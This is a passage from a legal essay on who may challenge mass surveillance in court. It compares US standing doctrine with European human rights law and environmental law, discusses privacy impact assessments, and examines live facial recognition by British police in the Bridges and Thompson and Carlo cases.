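Two organisations that support documentary film had less success challenging an earlier form of social media monitoring. In 2017 President Trump ordered stricter vetting of visa applicants, and the State Department later began requiring nearly all of them to list the social media accounts they had used in the previous five years. The organisations said that foreign film-makers were censoring themselves online or staying away from the United States. Judge Timothy Kelly dismissed the case in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), writing that the claims ran "headlong into the discretion" that Congress and the president have over immigration. He had first accepted that the organisations had standing to sue, but in 2025 the appeals court for the District of Columbia held that they did not.

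The facts differ in ways that may explain the different results. Under the visa rule, everyone had to answer the same question, whatever their politics, so a film-maker who feared a refusal had to guess how an official would use the answer. In the unions' case, officials had announced which opinions they were looking for and what would happen to people who held them. Most of the film-makers were abroad and hoping to visit, while the union members already had jobs and homes in the United States to lose. But the appeals court ruled before *First Choice*, and it might now give more weight to what reasonable people would do. Its decision does not bind Hellerstein, who sits in a different circuit, but it suggests that his order may not survive an appeal.

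### Whether judges should hear these cases

The law professor Jeffrey Vagle argued in a 2016 article, *Laird v. Tatum and Article III Standing in Surveillance Cases*, that *Laird* was a poor foundation for the high barrier that later courts have built on it. There is a good case for this view, because *Laird* was decided by one vote and concerned agents who mostly attended public meetings and read newspapers. Courts have since applied it to the interception of private calls. And although a person's fear is "subjective", judges can ask whether the surveillance exists and whether it would deter an ordinary person, much as they did in *First Choice*.

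Defenders of strict standing reply that it protects the separation of powers. Burger warned in *Laird* that looser rules would make federal courts "virtually continuing monitors" of the executive, a job that belongs to Congress through its control of the budget. Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, made the argument most fully in a 1983 essay. Scalia wrote that courts exist to protect individuals and minorities from the majority, so they should act when a policy singles somebody out. If a policy harms everybody alike, the majority is among its victims and can vote to change it. On this view, keeping diffuse harms out of court leaves them to the branch best placed to add up small losses and weigh them against the benefits.

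The argument is persuasive for some kinds of surveillance. If a city puts cameras in a square, residents can see them, complain about them and elect a different council. An unelected judge who hears from a few plaintiffs does not obviously know better than the council what residents would accept. Strict standing rules also keep courts from revealing secrets by accident. Alito noted in *Clapper* that if judges had to say whether a plaintiff was under surveillance, a terrorist could find out by filing a lawsuit.

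A political remedy works less well when voters do not know about the surveillance. Congress did respond to the Army's spying and to later revelations about the intelligence agencies, and in 1978 it passed the law that created the secret intelligence court. It also ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But both reforms followed leaks, the first by Pyle and others and the second by Snowden, and a system that depends on people breaking the rules to inform voters is a weak safeguard. Noncitizens cannot vote in federal elections, so the unions' case falls well within the role that Scalia left to judges. Chilling effects also pose a particular difficulty, because people who have been frightened out of politics are badly placed to seek a political remedy.

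The majority in *Clapper* said that its ruling did not put the 2008 law beyond review, partly because the government would have to notify criminal defendants if it used the intercepted evidence against them. It later emerged that prosecutors had not been giving the notice the justices expected, and the Justice Department changed its practice later in 2013. The majority also held that these plaintiffs could not sue merely because nobody else could. That will seem sensible to someone who thinks courts exist mainly to settle disputes between particular people, but not to someone who thinks they exist to keep the government within the law. Much of the disagreement over standing stems from this difference.

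The European Court of Human Rights makes surveillance laws easier to challenge than US courts do. Roman Zakharov, the head of a Russian publishing company, complained that Russian law made mobile phone operators install equipment that let the security services listen to calls. He could not prove that anyone had listened to his, but in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) the court still accepted him as a victim. It first asks whether the law could affect the applicant, either because he belongs to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses the service. It then considers the remedies available in his own country. If they are poor, the mere existence of the law counts as an interference with privacy. If they are effective, the applicant must show that something about his own situation puts him at risk. The approach in *Clapper* was almost the opposite, since the lack of another plaintiff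 did not help those who sued. The European court unanimously found that Russia had violated Zakharov's right to private life. It awarded him legal costs but no damages, holding that the finding itself was sufficient compensation. Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022.

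## Environmental law as a model

Roman Zakharov could challenge Russia's phone-tapping system without proving that anyone had tapped his phone. Since about 1970, lawyers trying to protect air and rivers have similarly wanted to bring challenges without proving harm to a particular person, because pollution often harms people whom nobody can name. Some courts responded by hearing cases from people who bore only a small share of the harm, and legislatures required officials to study a project's effects before approving it, even if no victim had come forward. Several scholars want to apply both methods to the harms of surveillance and AI.

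### Five law students and a freight charge

In December 1971 nearly all American railways asked a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to let them add 2.5 percent to most freight charges. Five law students in Washington, calling themselves Students Challenging Regulatory Agency Procedures (SCRAP), argued that the commission should have studied the environmental effects. They said the surcharge would discourage companies from shipping recyclable materials, so manufacturers would use more new timber and ore, and more rubbish would end up in parks, including those where the students hiked and fished.

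In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court let the students sue. Justice Stewart accepted that everyone who breathes the country's air could claim a similar harm, but wrote that courts should not turn people away "simply because many people suffer the same injury". Justice White, dissenting on this point with two colleagues, called the alleged injuries "remote, speculative, and insubstantial in fact".

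The causal chain from a freight charge to litter in a park has about as many steps as the one the Court rejected in *Clapper* forty years later. The outcomes differed partly because the students only had to allege their injuries at that stage, while the *Clapper* plaintiffs needed evidence. Stewart warned that a plaintiff must actually face harm, not just be able to imagine it.

The students gained little from winning this point. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, the trial court had no power to suspend the surcharge. *SCRAP II*, a 1975 article in the same journal, describes the commission's "tortured, bit by bit compliance" with the law under pressure from critics and lawsuits. That year the Supreme Court found the commission's environmental study adequate.

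### Naming a person and a place

The Supreme Court has rarely been so generous about standing since. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists objected that the government was no longer checking whether projects it funded abroad would harm endangered species. Two members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and said they hoped to return. Justice Scalia wrote that "some day" intentions were not enough. Justice Kennedy, who agreed, suggested that plane tickets might have made the difference. Tickets would have shown that the women would be where the damage was. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* did pay for flights, to avoid using the phone, but this did not help them because it did not show that anyone was listening.

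Scalia also ruled that Congress could not let every citizen sue over a skipped procedure. But he made an exception for people with a personal stake. Someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue if officials fail to study its environmental effects, even if she cannot prove that a study would have stopped the dam.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the state could sue because it owned coastal land that it was losing to the rising sea. It could sue even though the whole world shared the risk and regulating American cars would only slightly reduce it. The majority also gave Massachusetts special consideration because it was a state. Chief Justice Roberts objected that a harm to humanity at large was the opposite of a particular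 injury.

Massachusetts v. EPA is the nearest American equivalent to recognising a diffuse harm, and it suggests that state attorneys general might be good plaintiffs against mass surveillance. But Massachusetts could show that it was losing shoreline, while a state whose residents have become slightly less willing to speak has no physical loss to measure.

*Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) limited the use of statistics to establish standing. The US Forest Service had stopped inviting public comment on small sales of fire-damaged timber. Environmental groups first challenged one sale, in a forest that a member often visited, but the two sides settled that part of the dispute. The groups could not name a member who was sure to visit another affected site. In his dissent, Justice Breyer argued that with "many thousands" of such sales to come (quoted in Legal Planet's *New Standing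 Decision*, 2009) and hundreds of thousands of members, some members were bound to be affected.

The arithmetic supports Breyer. If each of 700,000 members had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across one of these sites, about 70 would do so, and the chance that none would is effectively zero. But Scalia, writing for a five-justice majority, said that accepting a "statistical probability" of harm to unnamed members would "make a mockery of our prior cases", according to the ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*.

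Requiring an organisation to name a member lets a judge question a real person about whether she uses the forest. But the rule makes it harder to challenge a harm that is certain to hurt somebody if nobody can predict whom. It is less of an obstacle to challenging surveillance of everyone, since Scalia made an exception for actions that affect all of an organisation's members. A group challenging cameras that scan every passer-by could name almost any member who lives nearby, but it would still have to show that being scanned is an injury.

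### The Swiss women and their association

The European Court of Human Rights took nearly the opposite approach to associations. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024), four women in their eighties and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Heatwaves are especially dangerous to older women, but the court rejected the four women's individual complaints because someone claiming to be a victim of climate change must face an especially intense risk and have a pressing need for protection.

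But the court allowed the association to bring the case without showing that any of its members would have qualified as a victim. The association had to be lawfully established, work on the issue, and genuinely represent people who faced the threat. The judges found, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life. This approach suits diffuse harms because the association represents an interest that no member could have defended alone. It also lets judges choose a serious organisation over the first individual to file a complaint. In June 2024, however, the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

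The court has been reluctant to apply this approach elsewhere. In *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025), which concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of toxic waste near Naples, it rejected the associations' complaints and treated the Swiss ruling as specific to climate change. But it accepted residents of the officially listed towns as victims without requiring them to prove that the waste had made them ill. Surveillance probably resembles the Italian case more than the Swiss one, because a resident of a monitored town can say where she was exposed even if she doesn't know how it affected her.

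### How an environmental impact statement works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (Froomkin, 2015) divides the process into four stages.

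Suppose a developer wants a federal permit to build a road across a marsh. The agency first checks whether NEPA applies. It does, because the law covers projects that need a federal permit as well as those the government funds. The agency then looks for a categorical exclusion, a type of activity it has already judged harmless. The new road would not qualify, though resurfacing an old one might. So the agency prepares an environmental assessment, a preliminary study of the likely effects and the alternatives. If the study shows no significant impact, the process ends. Otherwise the agency must write a full environmental impact statement.

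The full statement describes the road's effects, including any permanent damage, and compares the plan with alternatives such as a longer route around the marsh. Members of the public and other agencies can comment on a draft. The agency may then approve the road even if it expects the road to ruin the marsh. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions. If the statement is inadequate, someone with standing can sue, and a judge can order the agency to redo it.

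Froomkin estimates that only about one in a hundred projects that reach the assessment stage goes on to a full statement. Many developers avoid one by promising to limit the damage, for instance by building channels under the road so that the tide can still reach the marsh. Some critics call this evasion, while others think it shows that the law works, because the threat of a long study has produced a better road. It is hard to tell who is right, because agencies seldom check whether developers keep their promises.

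### "Individually minor but collectively significant"

An agency that reviews projects one at a time can approve a group of projects that together cause a disaster. Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of fertiliser a day before its fish start to die, and 25 farms each ask to discharge 5 kilograms a day. Each farm would use 5 percent of the river's capacity, so an agency might approve all 25 as insignificant. Together they would discharge 125 kilograms a day, and fish would start to die.

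American courts and officials began addressing cumulative environmental harm in the 1970s. In 1972 a federal appeals court observed that one more factory in an industrial area might push the damage past what the environment could bear. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that an agency considering several related proposals for one region must study their combined effects, though it gave agencies wide discretion to define the region. Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, issued binding rules requiring agencies to add a project's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out, because serious damage can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An assessor following these rules would start with the affected resource, such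 as a river, and estimate how much more damage it could withstand.

Those rules no longer exist. In 2020 the first Trump administration removed the requirement to consider cumulative effects, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025 the council withdrew all its NEPA rules, with effect from April, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. NEPA remains in force, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The council points out in its guidance that the law requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects but does not use the term "cumulative effects". An agency can still add up small harms, but no government-wide rule requires it to. California's rules for its own environmental law still use the old phrase almost word for word.

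The Supreme Court also gave agencies more freedom to leave effects out of their environmental reviews. Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* describes the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would carry oil in Utah. An appeals court had blocked the railway because the federal railway regulator had not properly studied the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the regulator did not have to study effects arising from separate projects.

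Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, also told judges to show "substantial deference" to agencies' decisions about what an environmental impact statement should cover. Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025) notes that the three liberal justices preferred the narrower reason that the regulator had no legal authority over drilling or refining. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or invented a new one. Schiff and Yates, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcome the ruling because they think some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a way to block construction.

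The Court's concern was reasonable, because a regulator that had to study everything a railway made easier might never finish. But if every agency studies only its own project, perhaps nobody will study their combined effect. The same could happen with surveillance. A city buying cameras could call a company's face database a separate project, and the company could say the same about the cameras, even though people lose their anonymity because the two are used together.

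### Privacy Impact Notices

Froomkin proposes requiring something like an environmental impact statement for surveillance. He compares mass surveillance to pollution because those who collect the data impose a burden on people who never agreed to it (an externality). Before starting a large project that could significantly affect privacy in public, an organisation would have to publish a Privacy Impact Notice describing what it planned to collect, the likely effects and the alternatives. Ideally the rule would cover private companies as well as government.

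Small or harmless projects would be exempt, and organisations could avoid a full notice by reducing the intrusion, perhaps by blurring faces. Organisations would also have to report regularly after the project began. Froomkin thinks this reporting matters more for data than for marshes, because someone may later find a way to link two collections that were harmless separately.

The notices would not ban anything, which Froomkin considers an advantage in a country that has repeatedly rejected European privacy law. He expects journalists and campaign groups to read them and put pressure on the projects that deserve it. His example is a wireless network that Seattle's police installed with a $2.6 million federal grant and no public consultation. Its 160 access points could track any phone that came within range with its Wi-Fi on. After the press reported on the network in 2013, the police said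 they would turn it off.

Froomkin also considered a shortcut, in which the Council on Environmental Quality would declare that surveillance damages "the quality of the human environment", which NEPA protects. He doubted that the council would agree, and the courts might not either. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that regulators did not have to consider local people's fear of restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of a nuclear accident, because NEPA was concerned with the physical environment. A chilling effect, like that fear, is a psychological response to a risk. The council has since given up its power to issue binding rules, so this shortcut no longer looks available.

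### Assessments that nobody could enforce

The United States already had a weaker version of Froomkin's notices. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to prepare a privacy impact assessment before they start collecting identifiable information electronically, and to publish it if practicable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, twice tried to enforce this duty.

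In 2017 a commission set up by President Trump to investigate election fraud asked the states for voter data without first publishing a privacy assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked a court to stop the collection (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity*, 2017, summarised by Justia). The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that EPIC did not have standing. It said the duty to write assessments exists to protect individuals' privacy, and EPIC was an organisation with no voter data of its own to protect. The court also said that any money EPIC spent looking for the missing information was spent by choice.

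EPIC then changed its bylaws so that it had members, and sued again when the government decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. In 2019 the court accepted that EPIC now had members, and EPIC could easily find one who would be affected because nearly everyone must answer the census, but the court still dismissed the case. In the opinion, reprinted in EPIC's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Judge Sentelle wrote that a missing assessment does not by itself injure anybody. EPIC would have to show a real harm to privacy, such as a leak. But the law forbids the Census Bureau to disclose people's answers, and the court would not assume that officials would break it. The members also could not claim that they had been denied information, because Congress meant the assessments to improve agencies' decisions, not to give the public a general right to read them.

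After these two rulings, hardly anyone can enforce the duty. An organisation that wants to read the assessment cannot sue because the law protects individuals, and an individual cannot sue until something has gone wrong, by which time the assessment is of little use. The neighbour of a proposed dam, by contrast, can sue before any flood because the court accepts that a flood would injure her.

Froomkin's notices would come with an explicit right to sue, which the 2002 law lacks. But under *TransUnion*, decided six years after his article, a resident challenging an incomplete notice about street cameras would still have to persuade a federal judge that the cameras harm her. State laws look more promising. Many states have copied NEPA, and Froomkin suggests they could also adopt privacy notices, which residents might then enforce in state courts.

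The lawsuits may still have achieved something. EPIC (2017) reports that its first filing led the commission to suspend the collection and delete the voter data it had obtained. This is the plaintiff's own account, and many states were also resisting the request. The citizenship question was also dropped, though EPIC's *Privacy Cases* says this followed a Supreme Court ruling in a related case.

### Taxing data

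In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) argues that Froomkin compared the wrong harm to pollution by focusing on the people whose data is collected rather than on everyone else. When political groups used Facebook data to influence voters in 2016, he argues, the main damage was to the election and to the people who had to live with its result. He uses this distinction to explain the "privacy paradox", in which people say they worry about data collection but hand over their data for free services. He suggests that they worry about what data collection does to society but find the services irresistible.

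This explanation is plausible, but people may also give up their data because one person's refusal would change nothing, or because they do not know how companies will use it, which is closer to Froomkin's view. Ben-Shahar overstates the novelty of his argument when he calls the harm to others "entirely neglected", since Regan had argued in 1995 that privacy has value to society. The harm in the election example is also less certain than the harm from an oil spill. Facebook's data did reach political campaigners, but it is much harder to show that it changed many votes.

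Ben-Shahar proposes three remedies from environmental law. Governments could limit what companies collect and how long they keep it, make companies pay for the harm when data leaks, or tax data collection as some countries tax carbon. He rejects the popular idea of making companies pay users for their data. Companies and users both contribute to data pollution, so a payment between them does nothing for the people outside the deal.

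The tax is the most original of these proposals and the hardest to design. A government can charge the same price for every tonne of carbon dioxide because each tonne warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, but personal records differ in how much harm they can do. If a government charged one cent per record, a weather app that stored 1,000 locations for each user would owe $10 per user. An app that recorded one appointment at an abortion clinic would owe one cent, even though that record could do far more damage in some places. Officials could set different rates for different kinds of data, but they would then need to estimate the harm from each. Liability for leaks is more practical because a leak happens on a date and involves a known set of records, but it would do nothing about data that a company keeps safe and uses to manipulate people.

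### Rights without proof of harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha drew more broadly on European environmental law, proposing public oversight, public monitoring, and procedural rights for people who cannot prove they have suffered harm.

Under public oversight, for example, a government office that wanted AI to help decide who receives benefits would assess the effects on democracy and the rule of law, as well as on individual rights, before designing or buying the system. It would publish the results and invite comments. Independent auditors would check the system once it was running. For monitoring, Smuha's model is the European Environment Agency, which collects information on the state of the environment across Europe. A similar body could track AI's effects on society over several years, which no single assessment would reveal.

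The procedural rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives people rights to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court. Smuha wants similar rights for AI, so that anyone could challenge a public body that had skipped an assessment. Such a right would have allowed EPIC's cases to go ahead if they had arisen in Europe.

But Smuha slightly overstates how broad the environmental right to go to court is. The convention lets countries require plaintiffs to show a sufficient interest, although it makes this easy for environmental organisations. The EU's own courts are stricter. In 2021 its highest court rejected a challenge to the bloc's climate targets by families from several countries because they could not show that the targets affected them differently from everyone else.

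Since 2023, a group of at least 4,000 people from at least five EU member states can ask an EU institution to review a decision that may break environmental law. They must show a sufficient public interest, but none has to show a personal injury. The threshold is arbitrary, but the number of people who care counts in favour of a review, whereas under most standing rules it is irrelevant or even a reason for suspicion. A similar rule for AI would be fairly easy to write.

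Public monitoring is probably the most useful of Smuha's proposals, because the other two depend on it. Unless someone has measured trust in public offices, an assessor cannot predict how much a system will damage it, and a citizen cannot contradict the prediction. Smuha acknowledges that abstract interests are harder to measure than oil spills, and proposes breaking them into smaller parts, as existing rule of law indexes do. Measuring those parts can reveal a decline but, as with trust in news, cannot show whether AI caused it.

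### Units and doses

Environmental regulators can estimate how many people pollution harms without identifying them, because they know roughly how much harm a given dose does. A 2020 review for the World Health Organization estimated that each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air raises the risk of death by about 8 percent. In a city where 10,000 people die each year, one additional microgram would therefore cause about 80 more deaths a year. An official could weigh those deaths against the cost of cleaner buses without knowing which 80 people would die.

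No such figures exist for surveillance, and Froomkin concedes that privacy has no standard unit. The law professor Dennis Hirsch suggested to him counting the pieces of data a company holds or leaks, much as one measures emissions from a chimney. Froomkin replied that outsiders cannot inspect a database the way they can test the air, and that nobody knows how much harm each piece of data does to the person it describes.

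Bits of identifying information would be a better unit than a count of records. An assessor could estimate how much a camera network would shrink the anonymity sets of the people who pass it, then add the effects of other networks, as the old rule on cumulative effects required. Thirteen systems that each halved a person's anonymity set would reduce it from about 8,000 people to one.

But bits measure exposure, not harm, and nobody has shown how much less people say or read for each bit they lose. The experiment with Swiss internet users could not establish a dose effect either. The harm also depends on who has the information. Benzene is equally dangerous whoever released it, but a record of a clinic visit can do more harm in a prosecutor's files than in a doctor's. Froomkin answers that this is a dispute about how much pollution to tolerate in return for its benefits. That does not really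 answer the objection, because an official cannot decide how much pollution to tolerate without some idea of the harm it does.

Assessments may be worth requiring even when data are lacking. Congress passed NEPA more than twenty years before the Harvard Six Cities study of 1993 gave some of the first strong evidence that fine particles shorten lives. Froomkin's main argument for his notices is that they would produce the missing information. This is a good argument for requiring organisations to disclose what they collect, which they already know, but a weaker one for requiring them to predict the effects on society, because a company with no dose-response data will probably guess.

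### Delay without a different decision

Froomkin's critics could also point out that environmental impact statements are slow and long. Those that US agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, and many ran to hundreds of pages because agencies feared that a court would find something missing. In 2023 Congress set a limit of two years and, in most cases, 150 pages, but two years is still a long time for software that its makers replace every few months.

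The delay may not change the decision. Regulators approved the Utah railway in December 2021 after an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, and Jones Day expected them to approve it again after the Supreme Court's ruling in 2025. The students in SCRAP fought a surcharge for three years, and the railways collected it for much of that time.

Cases that reach the Supreme Court are a poor sample, however, because there is nothing to litigate when a developer moves a road away from a marsh. Froomkin thinks the prospect of a notice would similarly lead organisations to drop their least valuable surveillance projects. This is plausible, but nobody can count the projects that were never proposed.

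Seattle has since tried something close to his proposal. A 2017 ordinance requires city departments to write a surveillance impact report and hear public comments before the council votes on a new technology. In October 2024 the council approved police cameras and a centre for watching them live, over the objections of civil liberties groups. Residents had not known about the wireless network beforehand, but they did know about the cameras, and they could vote against the councillors responsible. It is harder to say whether the reports have made surveillance in Seattle less intrusive. The follow-up reports Froomkin proposed would help answer that, and they should cost less than testing a river, because an organisation that collects data can count what it has collected.

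## Live facial recognition by British police

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main police force, publishes impact assessments on its website, much as Seattle's departments must. Some of them cover live facial recognition, in which software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a list of thousands of people the police are looking for. This differs from a Clearview search, which starts with one photograph and looks for a name.

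### From camera to deletion

Holgate and Farbey (2026) described how the Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition in a High Court ruling on the force's policy, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The cameras usually arrive in a van, and officers put up signs. The software finds each face in range and turns it into a "biometric template", a set of numbers describing its features. It then scores how closely the template resembles that of each person on the watchlist. If no score passes a set threshold, the software immediately deletes the template and blurs the face on the officers' screens. If a score passes, the software sends an alert, and a trained officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The Met deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and the video within 31 days, with some exceptions.

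From September 2024 to May 2025, the Met scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments, using watchlists that averaged 15,537 people. The Met cannot know how many different people it scanned. The software counts a commuter who passes twice as two faces, because it has deleted her template and cannot recognise her the second time.

The cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, according to Jacques (2025) in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, says over 3 million people were scanned that year. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures for a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) gives figures for Essex.

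| Where and when | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | 3,000,000 | 962 | 3,100 |
| Croydon pilot, six months | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2,200,000 | 117 | 18,800 |

A low arrest rate is not a decisive objection to live facial recognition, because searching a crowd for a few people requires scanning everyone else in it. But Essex Police scanned about six times as many faces per arrest as the Met, which suggests that scanning more people does not reliably catch more suspects. Statewatch reports 1.7 million scans but only 44 arrests in London in the first four months of 2026. That would be a large increase in scans, but the arrest figure is hard to reconcile with the 173 arrests from the Croydon pilot alone.

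False alerts have become rare. In roughly the first eight months of 2024, there was one for every 33,435 faces scanned. The Met raised its match threshold that July, and in the year to September 2025 it had 10 false alerts, or about one in 300,000 faces. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that none led to an arrest, but eight of the ten people were Black. Earlier laboratory tests had found no statistically significant difference by race. Ten is a small sample, but even if 40 percent of the people scanned had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more only about one time in 80. The software may not be the whole explanation, because if Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more chances to resemble someone on it.

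### Why South Wales Police's assessment failed

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned him in Cardiff on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist, and no officer spoke to him. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully.

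Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. South Wales Police's rules had two gaps. Officers could add people to a watchlist merely because they wanted intelligence about them, and the rules did not limit where officers could put the cameras.

The force's DPIA failed because of the same two gaps. The force acknowledged in it that facial recognition might seem intrusive and that the right to privacy was relevant, but assumed that its use of the cameras would respect that right. The judges had decided that it did not, and they thought this inevitably made the assessment inadequate too. They did not find that the force had underestimated how many people the cameras would affect or how much those people would mind.

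Bridges's lawyers also complained that the DPIA did not address freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. The judges did not rule on this because it fell outside the ground of appeal, so *Bridges* does not settle whether a police force can leave chilling effects out of a DPIA altogether.

### Whether small impacts add up

Bridges also argued that the scanning was disproportionate, and that the judges should weigh its impact on everyone who passed the cameras. They had already found the scanning unlawful and did not need to decide this point, but they addressed it because they had heard full argument. They noted that Bridges had complained only about what the police did to him. In any event, they wrote, the impact on each of the others was as negligible as the impact on him, and an impact with very little weight "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

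There is a reasonable case for this view. If small impacts always added up, enough momentary scans could outweigh the rescue of a kidnapped child, which few people would accept. Human rights also belong to individuals, and if a million people each have their face scanned and the data deleted, none of them has suffered anything like wrongful imprisonment. Keating describes philosophers who reject cost-benefit analysis for much the same reason. If being scanned does no harm at all, the total harm is also zero, however many people are scanned.

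However, the judges said the impact had some weight, though very little. Suppose the police scan 10,000 people one day and find three suspects, then scan 10 million another day and find three who are equally dangerous. If only the impact on a single passer-by counts, the two operations are equally proportionate. That is very hard to believe, and it resembles the mistake Parfit saw in thinking that nobody has a reason to pour a pint into the water cart.

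The judges also compared unlike things by describing proportionality as a balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community. This lets the police add up small gains in safety across everyone in Cardiff but count the loss of privacy only once, even though the same people experience both. A judge who refuses to multiply a small harm by the number of people affected should also refuse to multiply a small benefit. As Regan argued, privacy has a social value too.

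Multiplying the harm per person by the number of people identified can even understate the total, because identifying most of a crowd also takes anonymity from the people the cameras miss, as with the ten unnamed demonstrators.

The Court of Appeal's remark has two limits. The judges accepted that when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it may be right to weigh the impact on everyone affected. Their words "simply because" also leave room for numbers to matter for another reason, such as people no longer going to demonstrations.

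### *Thompson and Carlo*

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who had allegedly breached his bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually proved his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone.

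Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. Carlo had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced it would use facial recognition there, and she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for the same reason. The Met accepted that both had victim status. Unlike Tatum's group, Carlo could name events she had avoided because of the surveillance.

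The Met replaced its policy in September 2024, and the two sides settled the original claims, with a payment to Thompson. The case continued as a challenge to the new policy. Thompson and Carlo argued only that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. They accepted that the police may use live facial recognition and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate.

The policy allows cameras at hotspots for crime or missing persons, at important infrastructure and some public events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be. To find the crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and selects the worst quarter of the hexagons in each police area. Martin Utley, a professor who usually works on health care, estimated for the claimants that cameras could go in 85 percent of London under the policy, and later reduced this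 to 62 percent. The Met replied that crime hotspots covered 25 percent of London and that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6 percent. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports, partly because a rule can cover most of a city without being arbitrary.

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. One reason was that the policy requires an officer to decide whether each deployment is proportionate and to refuse it if not. The officer must consider whether the cameras would discourage people from protesting. The guidance warns that cameras outside a place of worship may keep people from praying there. The judges called this guidance "an effective safeguard against arbitrary outcomes".

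That finding is limited. An officer could follow every step and still wrongly conclude that the cameras would deter hardly anybody. The decision would not be arbitrary, but the protesters would still have stayed at home. Nobody had asked the judges whether officers were getting such decisions right.

For the same reason, the judges largely disregarded Carlo's evidence. They ruled that most of her first statement was inadmissible opinion, since she was campaigning against the policy and was not an independent expert. They also refused to admit two later statements. In one, Carlo described police stopping people who had covered their faces near the cameras, and said she worried that supporters would stay away from demonstrations. The judges replied that this concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether its rules were clear. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body,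 argued that chilling effects meant the police should need a stronger justification for using the cameras at protests. The judges wrote that its concerns might be important but were not relevant to this claim.

These rulings are defensible given how the claimants had framed their case. But the judges approved a safeguard against chilling effects without examining how large the effects were or whether the safeguard reduced them.

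Under the policy, a deployment is also less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. Holgate and Farbey considered this particularly important, although earlier in the judgment they had repeated the Court of Appeal's view that a negligible impact does not become weightier because more people are affected. The two positions are compatible because a police force may set itself a stricter standard than the law requires. But the Met can also drop a standard it chose for itself, and *Bridges* would give campaigners little help in getting it restored.

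William Page, a law lecturer writing on the blog Inforrm, reported that Thompson intended to appeal. It is unclear whether an appeal is pending.

### What the police write about chilling effects

An early version of the Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, from about January 2020, shows how easily a DPIA can miss people who stay away. It divides the public into people on the watchlist, people who pass the cameras, and everyone else. Because the police process no data about the last group, the assessment describes them only as people the cameras help to protect. Carlo, who was at home during the Coronation, would have been in this group, so the form would have treated her as a beneficiary. The Met said the processing might be high-risk because the technology was new, used biometric data, and matched one set of data against another. It concluded that its safeguards had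 dealt with all three concerns and that the remaining risk was not high.

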